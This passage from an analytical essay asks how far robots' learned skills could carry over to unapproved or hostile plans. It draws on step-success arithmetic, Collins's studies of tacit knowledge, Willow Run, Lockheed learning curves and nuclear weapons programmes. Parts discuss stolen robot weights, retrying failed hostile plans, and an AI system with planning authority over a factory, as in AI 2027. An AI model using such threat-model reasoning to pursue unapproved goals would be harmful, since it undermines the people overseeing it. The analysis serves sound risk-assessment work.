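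| Success per attempt | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, one retry each | Thirty steps, no retries | Thirty steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 39% | 0.002% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 4.2% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | 74% | 99.7% |

Reliability per step therefore matters more as plans get longer. In the hardest condition on the real arm, LabVLA completed a four-step task with a funnel 70% of the time, or about 91% per step. At that rate, it would complete ten steps 41% of the time. The 99% row corresponds to GEN-1's results after an hour of data per task. An owner who gave a robot that much practice at each of ten tasks would also unintentionally make a ten-step plan built from them fairly reliable.

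Real steps are rarely independent. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about four of the 153 novices would have managed both. At least nine did, since nine completed the whole core sequence. Some people are better at laboratory work, and the trial counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which also makes failures cluster. Robots' successes probably cluster too, because a well-aligned camera helps with every step. If so, the calculation is too pessimistic for a plan made of similar steps. But a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, so a robot that pours successfully 43% of the time will complete a plan that includes pouring at most 43% of the time, even if it presses buttons perfectly.

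A low chance of completion is also less reassuring if the robot can start over. At 2.8% per run, it would need about 35 full runs on average to succeed once, and a hostile plan may need only one success. The main limits are then time, materials and the risk that somebody notices, and these depend more on the fourth premise of the argument than on the robot's skill.

### When a second attempt is impossible

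A retry is possible only if the robot notices the failure and still has something to work with. Let r be the share of failed attempts that the robot both notices and can undo. With one retry, the chance of completing a step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) × r × p.

The first term is the probability that a step succeeds at the first attempt. The second is the probability that it fails, the robot recovers and the next attempt succeeds. At 70% per attempt, r = 1 gives the 39% in the table for ten steps. If the robot notices and can undo only half of its failures, the figure falls to 11%.

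Some failures can't be undone because they use up or spoil the material. A robot can pick up a closed tin it has dropped, but it can't recover a sample that has been spilled, contaminated or heated for too long. It can start again only if it has kept a spare sample and can repeat all the earlier work on it.

Other failures go unnoticed at first. A wrong quantity or material may look exactly like the right one, and the mistake is discovered several steps later, if at all. The robot then has to work out which step went wrong and repeat it. Ren and colleagues describe the same problem in written procedures, where an early failure cascades through every later step.

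People notice such errors largely through tacit knowledge. A cook, for example, can hear that the oil is too hot. Hong and colleagues give the laboratory example of judging the health of cells by eye, which they suggest people learn better from a demonstration than from text. Checking advice also takes experience. The language models often recommended incorrect materials for the DNA task. Participants who used them made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to arrive at a correct one. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, whereas an expert would discard it and ask again.

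Participants could send their assembled DNA to a sequencing service every day and had the results within 24 hours, which made errors easier to find. Even with these checks, fewer than one in five got both required pieces of DNA right.

Laboratory robots are further behind in this respect. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown LabVLA recognising or explaining its own failures. This may be partly due to its training, because their software discards failed runs before saving the laboratory recordings, so the recordings contain no examples of a procedure going wrong. The software can identify failed runs because it tracks every object in the simulation, including how far a beaker is out of place or tilted. A robot at a real bench has to judge the same things from cameras and any other sensors it has.

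The gap probably won't last, because few laboratories would leave a robot alone with expensive samples if it couldn't tell when it had ruined one. Developers could train robots on labelled failures, as Physical Intelligence does with π0.7, or connect them to instruments that measure the result of each step. A robot that learned to spot a spoiled sample in approved work could probably spot one in unapproved work with similar materials, which would increase r for both. For a long plan, learning this could matter more than training on another hundred household tasks.

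## Laboratories that tried to copy a laser and a measurement

The novices in the Massachusetts trial had little laboratory experience, whereas the sociologist Harry Collins studied experienced physicists who were trying to reproduce what colleagues elsewhere had already achieved. These physicists had the same goal as their colleagues and needed nearly the same equipment and movements, so their general skill should have carried over easily.

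### The TEA laser

Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Raising the pressure makes a gas laser more powerful, but an electric discharge in dense gas usually collapses into a spark instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by using pulses too short for a spark to form, and kept the device secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and any laser laboratory already had much of it.

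In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one: a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. It was easy to tell who had succeeded, because the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

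Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. He heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Even laboratories in contact with a successful builder often failed at first, then made more visits and calls. One British group outside his sample built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

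Secrecy accounts for some of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that researchers publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully and volunteered nothing else. So the fact that the early articles failed doesn't show that adequate instructions were impossible. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help, and notes that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

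### Details that nobody knew were important

Secrecy can't explain the failures that followed open visits. Collins argues that the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One developer told him he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. Builders like him couldn't tell visitors which details to copy, and visitors didn't know which to ask about.

In an example Collins gave Physics Today, a heavy capacitor stores the charge for each pulse and releases it into an electrode at the top of the laser. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. But a long wire has a high *inductance*, meaning it opposes sudden changes in current, so the laser fails. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one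 too, though many of them did not know that the length of the wire mattered.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, objects that this is hardly a case of knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the wire. People got the short wire simply by copying a design. The objection is reasonable, but success still depended on the wire being short, and builders who didn't know this could easily have made it too long without noticing.

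People also took trouble over details that did not matter. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved surface of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had succeeded completely with electrodes shaped roughly using templates and a file, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

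### An experienced builder's second laser

Collins wrote in 1974 that anyone who had built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days. But *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* describes a case from his 1985 book, *Changing Order*, in which a scientist with one working laser had surprising difficulty building a second like it, even though he had explicit instructions.

This is only one case, and other builders may have had no trouble. But it is the closest of Collins's laser cases to a robot's situation, because the builder relied on his own experience and didn't have to learn from someone else. He wanted the same result by the same process, and only the parts and their exact arrangement were new. If he didn't know everything that made the first laser work, he couldn't be sure of reproducing all of it in the second.

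### Ringing sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a similar problem with a measurement. The *quality factor*, or Q, of an object indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. It is

Q = π × f × τ,

where f is the number of vibrations per second and τ is the time it takes the vibrations to shrink to about 37% of their original size. The sapphire crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of Q up to 400 million, which at that frequency means a τ of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, or less than 7 minutes. Physicists wanted to know who was right because they were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, where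 a high Q reduces noise.

The Russians had reported such results for about 20 years, but Western laboratories had been trying to match them for only some of that time, so the skill took less than 20 years to learn. Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had also kept the groups apart, some Western physicists doubted the results, and others could not rule out that the Russians had better crystals.

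To measure Q, a physicist hangs a crystal in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps out the surrounding air. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the vibrations as they fade. Nearly every mistake drains energy from the crystal and makes the measured Q too low.

In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards, a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then worked for three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind and tried 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another one, and after a further week's work they measured a Q above 100 million.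 A Glasgow physicist who had been there during his visits later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal and with no Russian present.

### What the visits conveyed

The Glasgow group learned, among other things, how to spend their time. They had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved this, because a rougher vacuum was good enough until the final measurement. They had also tended to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas he would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

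The group had used long threads, which are more likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. Checkhov used very short ones. A book by the Russians already contained a diagram with a short thread, but with no indication that the length was important, and Collins points out that a reader could easily take it as schematic. Collins calls this *mismatched salience*. A new experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and the two sides pay attention to different ones until they watch each other work.

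The book also recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. It could not specify the right amount, because physicists had no vocabulary for it. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little could make the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist learned to judge the amount by the band of grease that a thread left behind.

Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked well with some people's skin and badly with others'. In their notebook, they recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

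A few days in Moscow also convinced the visitors that the results were genuine, although they had not seen a high reading, so they persisted through months of failure. Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that others know how long to keep trying.

### How specific the skill was

The copies had the same goal as the original work and were meant to follow the same process, using objects that differed slightly from one laboratory to another. Ordinary movements, such as tightening a clamp or drawing a thread through fat, were not the obstacle. Yet the physicists' general expertise was not enough. This supports the view that skill is specific, since the missing elements were as small as the length of a wire or the thickness of a film of grease, which a list of motor primitives would not include.

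The studies also give some evidence of a broader ability. Laboratories with relevant experience tended to need fewer visits to learn the laser. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory needed his earlier experience to recognise why another laboratory's laser worked. The sapphire skill, once learned, survived a move to Stanford. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian result, using tungsten wire, so a visit was not essential.

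Collins acknowledges that the laser was probably an unusually good illustration of his argument, because it was too new for physicists to have learned the relevant tricks during their training. Pinch (2013) questions some of his other examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Techniques generally become easier to transfer as people discover what matters, partly by trying to copy them. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating one another's experiments and report in *Replication after Collins* that the work forces researchers to think about what counts as the same experiment and what part skill plays. Eventually a company may sell the device ready-made, and one British laboratory that had failed to build a TEA laser bought one.

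### Copying a network instead of teaching a person

Most of these failures occurred when one person tried to pass a skill to another. A robot's learned skill is stored in its network's weights, which an owner can copy exactly and load onto any number of similar robots. This removes several obstacles the physicists faced.

The most obvious difference between human and robot skill is in how it is passed on. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and his development work stopped for the whole year because so many people wanted to hear from him. A robot's skill can be copied as a file with almost no effort, and nobody has to know which parts of the skill matter. If a robot has learned to leave a thin film of grease, every copy will do the same, even if nobody ever noticed it.

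Staff turnover stops being a problem for the same reason. Four of the 12 transfers of laser-building skill that Collins mapped involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. A laboratory can lose a skill when such a person leaves, but it keeps a saved network. A company can still protect a skill by keeping the weights secret, but it can't rely on incomplete answers to limit what others learn. A thief who copies the weights gets everything the network learned, unlike a visitor who asked the wrong questions and left with only part of the skill.

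However, the weights contain only what the network learned, and success may also depend on things outside it. Fred-grease is the clearest example, because another physicist could have learned every movement Fred made without having skin like his. Or suppose a robot learns to wire lasers in a workshop where a shelf happens to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The robot has no reason to learn that the wire must be short. A copy with an identical network, working in a workshop without the shelf, will use a longer wire, and its laser will fail.

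Each copy is therefore much like the scientist with the second laser, who had lost none of his knowledge but was working with a new apparatus. Local materials can also vary. Checkhov left the Glasgow group a poorer crystal than he had thought. The simulated robots in LIBERO-Plus succeeded much less often when only a camera moved, so a copy could fail just because its camera was mounted in a different place.

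Identical copies also share blind spots. Because laboratories made their electrodes in different ways, physicists discovered that rough ones worked, whereas a thousand copies of one robot might all make them with the same unnecessary precision. But if the copies worked in a thousand different workshops and their owner trained the next network on all the results, that network could learn which conditions matter much faster than seven competing laboratories did. It could also be as patient as Checkhov, provided that the materials were cheap.

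Such trial and error needs a clear sign of success, and both of Collins's cases had one. The laser either fired or did not, and a higher measured Q was almost certainly closer to the true value. When he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he found that physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything, so a robot could not have learned from more attempts alone whether its detector worked.

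Whether a robot's skill carries over to an unapproved goal depends heavily on where the robot works. Someone who misuses it at the bench where it learned keeps the same wiring, materials and unnoticed conditions, but a thief who installs the weights elsewhere has to rediscover those conditions.

### What Collins thinks machines could learn

In his later work, Collins judges much tacit knowledge by whether a machine could do the task, however people do it. A skilled typist slows down when thinking about the keys, but he considers this a limit of human bodies and brains that has "nothing to do with the task as a task". A machine could type by explicit rules as fast as any person. His claim that a machine could ride a bicycle by following a written rule rests on a formula from Polanyi. A cyclist who leans by an angle α at speed v has to steer along a curve of radius

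r ∝ v² / α.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins confuses the task with a person's knowledge of it. But the task is the right thing to examine when predicting what a robot can do. Judged by the task, a machine could learn to grease a thread or place a capacitor once it or somebody else had discovered that these details matter.

Collins makes an exception for collective tacit knowledge, which he thinks people have only by belonging to a society. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, his examples include the craft knowledge that is hard to move between laboratories without moving people. That would put part of laser building beyond machines. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he still says the ability to make the laser work spreads through "socialization, not information transmission".

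His own analysis of the sapphire case is more favourable to machines. He concluded that the visits had probably not conveyed any of the deepest kind of knowledge, which people absorb as they absorb a native language, because the Russian and Scottish physicists already shared a scientific culture. They mostly passed on details that one person could show another, some of which they could put into words once they had noticed them. A robot might still lack the shared culture that made those lessons easy to follow. The Glasgow group also relied on that culture when they decided, after months of failure, that Checkhov was worth trusting for another week. A machine with plenty of time and thread could keep trying without making that judgement.

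## Car factories that built bombers, and what production records show

Collins's physicists were copying single pieces of apparatus, whereas at Willow Run, a plant in Michigan, a whole organisation applied its skill to a new product. In 1941 the carmaker Ford proposed to build the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber, at a rate that established aircraft makers considered preposterous.

### Ford's plan

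Charles Sorensen, the engineer behind Ford's moving assembly line for the Model T, visited an aircraft factory and found workers scrambling over the planes with little coordination. In his own account, reproduced in Strategos' *Willow Run*, he compares a Ford car to a garage and a Liberator bomber to a skyscraper. But he thought the same fundamentals applied to mass-producing cars, bombers, egg beaters or wristwatches. He worked through the night and, according to Strategos, sketched a plant a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide that would finish one bomber an hour.

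He planned to break the aircraft into units, design a separate production layout for each, and deliver the finished units to the main line in the right order. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the factory by The Henry Ford museum, reports that his team divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and then 69 subassemblies.

The aircraft industry was sceptical. According to Assembly Magazine, a car of the time had about 15,000 parts and weighed around 3,000 pounds, while a B-24 weighed 18 tons and had 450,000 parts and 360,000 rivets in 550 sizes. Dutch Kindelberger, the president of North American Aviation, said, "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight." He and Sorensen were on opposite sides of the dispute about transfer described in the first section. Sorensen believed in a general ability to organise production, while Kindelberger thought that a manufacturer's skill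 depends on what it makes.

### Early failures and later output

Business Insider reports that Ford won a contract in March 1941 for 800 complete bombers and 1,200 kits of parts. Critics called its Willow Run plant "Will it Run?" The first bomber came off the line on 1 October 1942, but the plant had assembled only 56 by the end of December, according to Assembly Magazine.

Tooling was part of the trouble. A car maker pays for dies and fixtures that each shape or hold one particular part, because they save labour on thousands of copies. Ford's usual methods therefore needed a fixed design, but the government kept changing the bomber's, and each modification required expensive and slow updates to the assembly line, according to The Henry Ford museum. The British aircraft industry, which was not organised purely for mass production, had kept considerable flexibility for such changes.

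Ford also had to find a workforce, which eventually numbered about 42,500, and train it continuously. New employees attended lectures on the aircraft industry in classrooms at the plant, where specialists such as riveters also learned their trade.

Output eventually reached the planned rate. Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned* reports 14 bombers a day in March 1944, and The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944* gives a peak average of one every 63 minutes. The two figures agree if the line ran for about 15 hours a day. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that Ford had produced 8,685 Liberators by the end of June 1945, including 1,893 kits sent to plants in Fort Worth and Tulsa for final assembly.

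Jalopnik says the rate rose because Ford redesigned the bomber to make it easier to manufacture and divided the work into smaller portions. Both changes made building a bomber more like building a car, so some of the apparent transfer came from changing the new job to suit the old skill. A person with an unapproved goal could similarly choose a plan that suits what the robot already does well.

### How much of car making carried over

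Sorensen's method of dividing a product into units and timing their arrival at the line carried over well. Ford's habit of investing in special tools also carried over well, although it caused delays until the company learned to cope with design changes. Handwork carried over less, as the workers brought little aircraft skill with them and needed lectures on what an aircraft factory does.

*The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, gives technical reasons to expect only limited carry-over from cars to aircraft. Cars used heavier materials whose alignment was simpler and less critical, so car makers' tooling concentrated on making parts rather than assembling them. The equipment inside a car was also simpler and had more room around it. These differences help explain why the car industry did more wartime work on aircraft engines, which were closer to what it already made, than on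 airframes, the bodies and wings.

Assembly Magazine concludes that Ford proved the sceptics wrong, though "not easily nor entirely". It credits Willow Run with 8,645 Liberators, slightly fewer than SlashGear does, and four factories run by aircraft companies with 9,808. Willow Run's large share shows that a car maker could build bombers, but it is weak evidence that experience with cars was the reason. The plant was enormous, so a fair comparison would use hours of labour per aircraft. Aircraft companies were also changing their methods. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, describes the whole industry's move from handwork to mass production, as national output rose from about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 to more than 96,000 in 1944.

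The timing suggests that Ford's skill at making cars carried over partly to bombers. Ford's experience gave it a workable plan at the start, but the company needed about three years to carry it out. The first bomber came off the line about 19 months after the contract, and the plant took another 17 months to reach 14 a day.

At Willow Run, Ford's planners knew much of the process but had to teach thousands of people the handwork, which is almost the reverse of the Massachusetts trial, where the novices had the manual skill but didn't know the process. Counting shared movements would have missed most of what Ford contributed.

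### The second version of an airliner

No company without Ford's background built the same plant, so we can't calculate how much practice that background saved. Lockheed's records for a later aircraft, the L-1011 TriStar airliner, allow such a calculation. *Learning and Forgetting*, a 2000 economics article by Benkard, uses the hours that Lockheed's own workers spent on each aircraft between 1970 and 1984. The company built 250, and the records are complete for 238.

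Economists usually describe this kind of learning with the equation

L = A × E^θ,

where L is the labour needed for one aircraft, A is a constant and E is experience, which in the simplest version is the number of aircraft already built. The exponent θ is negative, so labour falls as experience grows. For the first 112 aircraft Benkard estimated θ at −0.51, which means that each doubling of experience cut the labour by about 30%. Number 112 took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth of what the first had taken.

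After that the hours went up again, which the simple equation can't explain because the number of aircraft already built never falls. Benkard therefore changed the definition of experience in two ways. He let it fade with time, and he let work on one version of the aircraft count only partly towards the other. For either version,

experience this month = δ × experience last month + aircraft of this version built last month + λ × aircraft of the other version built last month.

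If δ and λ are both 1, no experience fades and all of it transfers. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96 a month, which leaves only 61% of the original experience after twelve months. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and in slack years the company laid off workers whom it often couldn't get back. A union agreement also let senior workers move into vacant jobs or displace junior workers during layoffs, so one vacancy could set off as many as ten changes of position, each of which might require retraining. The records can't show how much of the loss came from workers leaving or changing jobs and how much from individuals forgetting.

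The two versions were very similar. The later one, the L-1011-500, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different layout for the cargo compartment and galley, and the company built both in the same plants. Benkard nevertheless estimated λ at only 0.70. With the exponent from this fuller model, −0.63, the first -500 took

0.70^−0.63 ≈ 1.25

times as much labour as another aircraft of the original type would have taken, or about 25% more.

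Benkard interprets 0.70 to mean that about 70% of the production tasks overlapped. Taken literally, this would mean the first -500 needed much more labour than his own equation gives. Suppose Lockheed had the equivalent of 20 aircraft's experience, and that 30% of the work was completely new and the rest completely familiar. If each task followed the same learning curve, the first -500 would have needed about 2.7 times the usual labour. His equation gives an increase of only 25%, which suggests that experience also helped with the parts that had changed, as the general view of transfer would predict.

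The estimate of λ is the least certain of Benkard's main results. Adding forgetting to the simple equation accounted for most of the rise in hours, and adding partial transfer improved the fit only slightly. In alternative versions of the model, λ ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, and one estimate was too imprecise to rule out complete transfer. Benkard also tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977 and the difficulty of increasing production or making two versions at once, but none explained the records as well.

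He also used the model to estimate how many hours each aircraft would have taken under different schedules. The actual aircraft took 381,500 hours on average. A steady schedule would have taken 385,100 with both versions and 373,700 with only one. Building that one version twice as fast would have reduced the average to 324,600, because less experience would have faded before the work was finished. Keeping in practice therefore mattered more to the average than avoiding the change of version. A saved robot network would not lose skill during a slack year, but the experiments with π0.5 suggest that training it on a new job might overwrite some of the old skill.

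### Whether skill follows tasks

Lockheed's workers changed products within one company. Workers who change occupations provide a wider range of cases, from a carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker to one who becomes a baker. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) used German data to test whether skill is tied to the tasks people do rather than to their occupation.

They started with surveys of about 30,000 employees in each of four periods between 1979 and 1999. The surveys asked whether people did any of 19 tasks at work, such as repairing, teaching or selling. Each of 64 occupations then had a list of 19 numbers, the shares of its male workers who did each task. For two occupations with lists p and q, the distance is

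distance = 1 − (p · q) / (|p| × |q|).

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have no tasks in common. Bakers and cooks are close together, and paper-making and printing are the closest pair, at a distance of 0.002. The longest possible move is from banker to unskilled construction worker.

Gathmann and Schönberg then applied this measure to the careers of more than 100,000 workers in the social security records from 1975 to 2001. They assumed that workers keep less of their skill the further they move, from all of it between identical occupations to none for the longest move. Someone who spent four years in one occupation and moved a quarter of the maximum distance would start the new one with credit for three years. Because the researchers assumed partial transfer, the evidence for it has to come from what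 workers did and earned.

Workers moved to similar occupations much more often than if they had chosen at random in proportion to the number of people in each occupation. Their pay fits the theory too. Among university graduates, the coefficient linking the old wage to the new one was 0.35 for the closest moves, 0.31 for the median move and nearly zero for the longest. Each year in the previous occupation raised the new wage by 2.3% after the closest moves and, based on the study's coefficients, by about 1.6% after the median move. Workers who lost their jobs took a 12% pay cut if they found similar work, and almost three times that if they had to move to a very different occupation.

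These workers were not assigned to their new jobs at random. Someone who moves to a very different job may have been unhappy or badly suited to the old one, which would also weaken the connection between their wages in the two jobs. Gathmann and Schönberg acknowledge this problem in their wage comparisons. Wages are also an indirect measure of skill.

Still, the study meets the first section's standard for the theory of identical elements. It names the elements beforehand and finds that they predict something. A list as coarse as "repairing" and "teaching" was enough for that, although an employer could not use it to judge whether a printer could run a particular paper machine. The published version, *How General Is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010), concludes that skills are more portable than economists had thought.

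The results are less clear for manual work. In the 2008 draft, skill tied to tasks accounts for at least 40% of wage growth over ten years among university graduates, 35% among people with no vocational qualification, and 25% among people who had completed an apprenticeship. The figure for apprentices might be expected to be larger if their skills were mostly combinations of widely shared tasks. Much of what apprentices learn may apply only to one trade, or the 19 tasks may describe office work in more detail than craft work.

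### Partial transfer as a measure

In the Lockheed and German studies, old practice counts towards the new work at a discount. If a learner has E units of old practice and each is worth λ units of practice on the new job, the learner starts with a credit of λE. A beginner who needs N₀ units to reach some standard can be compared with this learner, who needs N₀ − λE. The savings from the first section are then

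savings = λE / N₀,

up to a limit of 100%. With λ at 0.70, a company that has the equivalent of 60 aircraft's experience on one version would save 42% of the practice that a beginner would need 100 aircraft to get.

This separates how similar the jobs are from how much earlier practice there was, which a single savings figure combines. A robot model with 100,000 hours of earlier training would start with a credit of 1,000 hours even if λ were only 1%. The very large savings that Skild AI reports for S1 are therefore compatible with the old and new tasks being only modestly similar.

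The formula is weak when one essential part of a job is completely unfamiliar. In the formula, more practice on old tasks can make up for any shortage of practice on new ones, but carrying beakers wouldn't necessarily teach a robot to pour, however much it practised. Lockheed could also make up for missing skill with extra hours of work, which isn't possible for a step that allows only one attempt. Where extra attempts are possible, partial transfer adds delay and expense but probably doesn't stop the work, much like the missing know-how in Dennis's weapons programmes.

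### Know-how that stays in the plant

Workers don't hold all of an organisation's know-how. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied a major car maker's assembly plant, using detailed data on hundreds of processes along the production line. They found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the resulting knowledge, which fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might report that a door panel keeps slipping, and an engineer might then add a clamp. The next person at that station would benefit from the clamp without having heard about the problem.

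Lockheed, by contrast, lost a great deal of what it had learned when workers left. Benkard suggests that this is because industries learn in different ways. Where machines do most of the work, engineers learn by making small adjustments to the process, and the adjustments stay in place. Building airliners takes a great deal of human labour, and a team may spend four weeks on one assembly, so learning comes mainly from people repeating their tasks.

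Even at Lockheed, part of the skill lay in how the work was arranged. Benkard mentions that the company twice moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane, to a new site. The move made during a production run had a "disastrous" effect, but the one made between runs did little harm. Executives also told him they avoided even changes meant to improve efficiency, because disrupting workers' routines could lower productivity.

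Equipment can be specific or general. In Benkard's example, a die makes only one part, whereas a hand-held welder can join many different parts. He makes the same distinction for workers. Knowing how to weld is useful in many jobs, but knowing the details of welding one assembly may not be.

An AI system that controls a factory's robots but not the rest of the plant would therefore lack the clamp, the delivery schedule and the records that show which station is producing faults. A copy installed elsewhere would also lack them, like the copied laser-building network in the last section. Documents would supply some of what was missing. Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant Manual, 1943-1944* recorded the planned assembly process, but someone who stole it would still have lacked the presses.

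Robots doing unapproved work in the same factory would still have its equipment, but much of it would suit only the approved product. A press with dies for car doors is little use for making anything else. General tools such as welders and drills would be more useful, so a workshop that makes many products would help an unapproved project more than a highly specialised production line would. Simple sabotage, as in the paint shop, would not depend on having such tools.

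The barrier would also be much lower if the same system planned the layout, ordered the parts and had access to the quality records. It could then do the planning that Sorensen did at Willow Run as well as the robots' handwork. The AI in *AI 2027* has this kind of authority. A company may save money on coordination by giving one system both the planning and the handwork, but that system would also get practice at changing a production process, which robots confined to their stations would not get.

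## Nuclear weapons programmes and the skills they borrowed

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme drew on skills that other countries had taught for peaceful purposes, whereas Ford and the US government both wanted the company's skill to go into bombers. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that South Africa began sending students abroad in the early 1960s. The country also posted a few people to foreign nuclear facilities under Atoms for Peace, an American programme for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, worked on a reactor programme in Germany, and five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. By 1979 South Africa had a nuclear weapon.

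How much such training contributes to a weapon depends on how much of the necessary skill exists outside weapons work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that an important part of that skill exists only within weapons work. They studied the history of the first atomic bombs, interviewed weapons designers and compared later national programmes. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

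### Why Los Alamos grew

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943, when physicists already understood the basic idea of the weapon. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough material for it. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's first director, had written in 1942 that the theoretical problems might need only three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

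Part of the increase came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. But MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of it to practical jobs that the physicists had dismissed as simple. The laboratory had to design equipment it had expected to buy from the armed forces. In 1944 one of its materials behaved differently from the early samples, so the team replaced one design with another that depended on physics most of them knew less well. Each new problem required its own specialists and instruments. The laboratory had started out like a big university physics department, but it became an organisation of people with narrow, specific tasks.

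Many of these people brought skills from ordinary work. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle tiny samples. Their goal and the objects they handled changed, but the delicate movements presumably stayed much the same. IBM punched-card machines did some of the calculations. A group of women, many of them married to the scientists, did others on mechanical calculators, each repeating one operation, such as adding or multiplying, and passing the result on.

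Dennis adds that American physicists of that generation had often learned electronics through amateur radio. Building their own sets taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole bomb project, had previously managed the construction of the Pentagon. Like Sorensen at Ford, he was skilled at coordinating people and supplies on a huge scale.

Nobody had built an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project, so its physicists learned how while working on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that much of what they learned was tacit. They concede that the physicists may only have lacked written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but the historians who compiled it were not trying to separate tacit from written knowledge.

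### What weapons designers learned from tests

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied tacit knowledge in later weapons work by interviewing nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. By then, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that predicted how a weapon would perform. The programs rested mostly on well-established physics, so an outsider might have expected them to make experience unnecessary.

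The computer programs that nuclear weapons designers used left out some of the physics and approximated the rest. A prediction of explosive power counted as "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured figure, and sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers relied on judgement to decide which results to trust and whether a small change would matter. One of them had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed.

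They estimated that a new designer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Dennis also estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. People with advanced training in a related science evidently still had a great deal to learn. Their training may have saved time, but we can't calculate how much without a figure for people who lacked it.

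Full tests were expensive and politically sensitive, so designers had few chances to find out whether they were right. They learned largely by working with senior colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another put the number at about 70.

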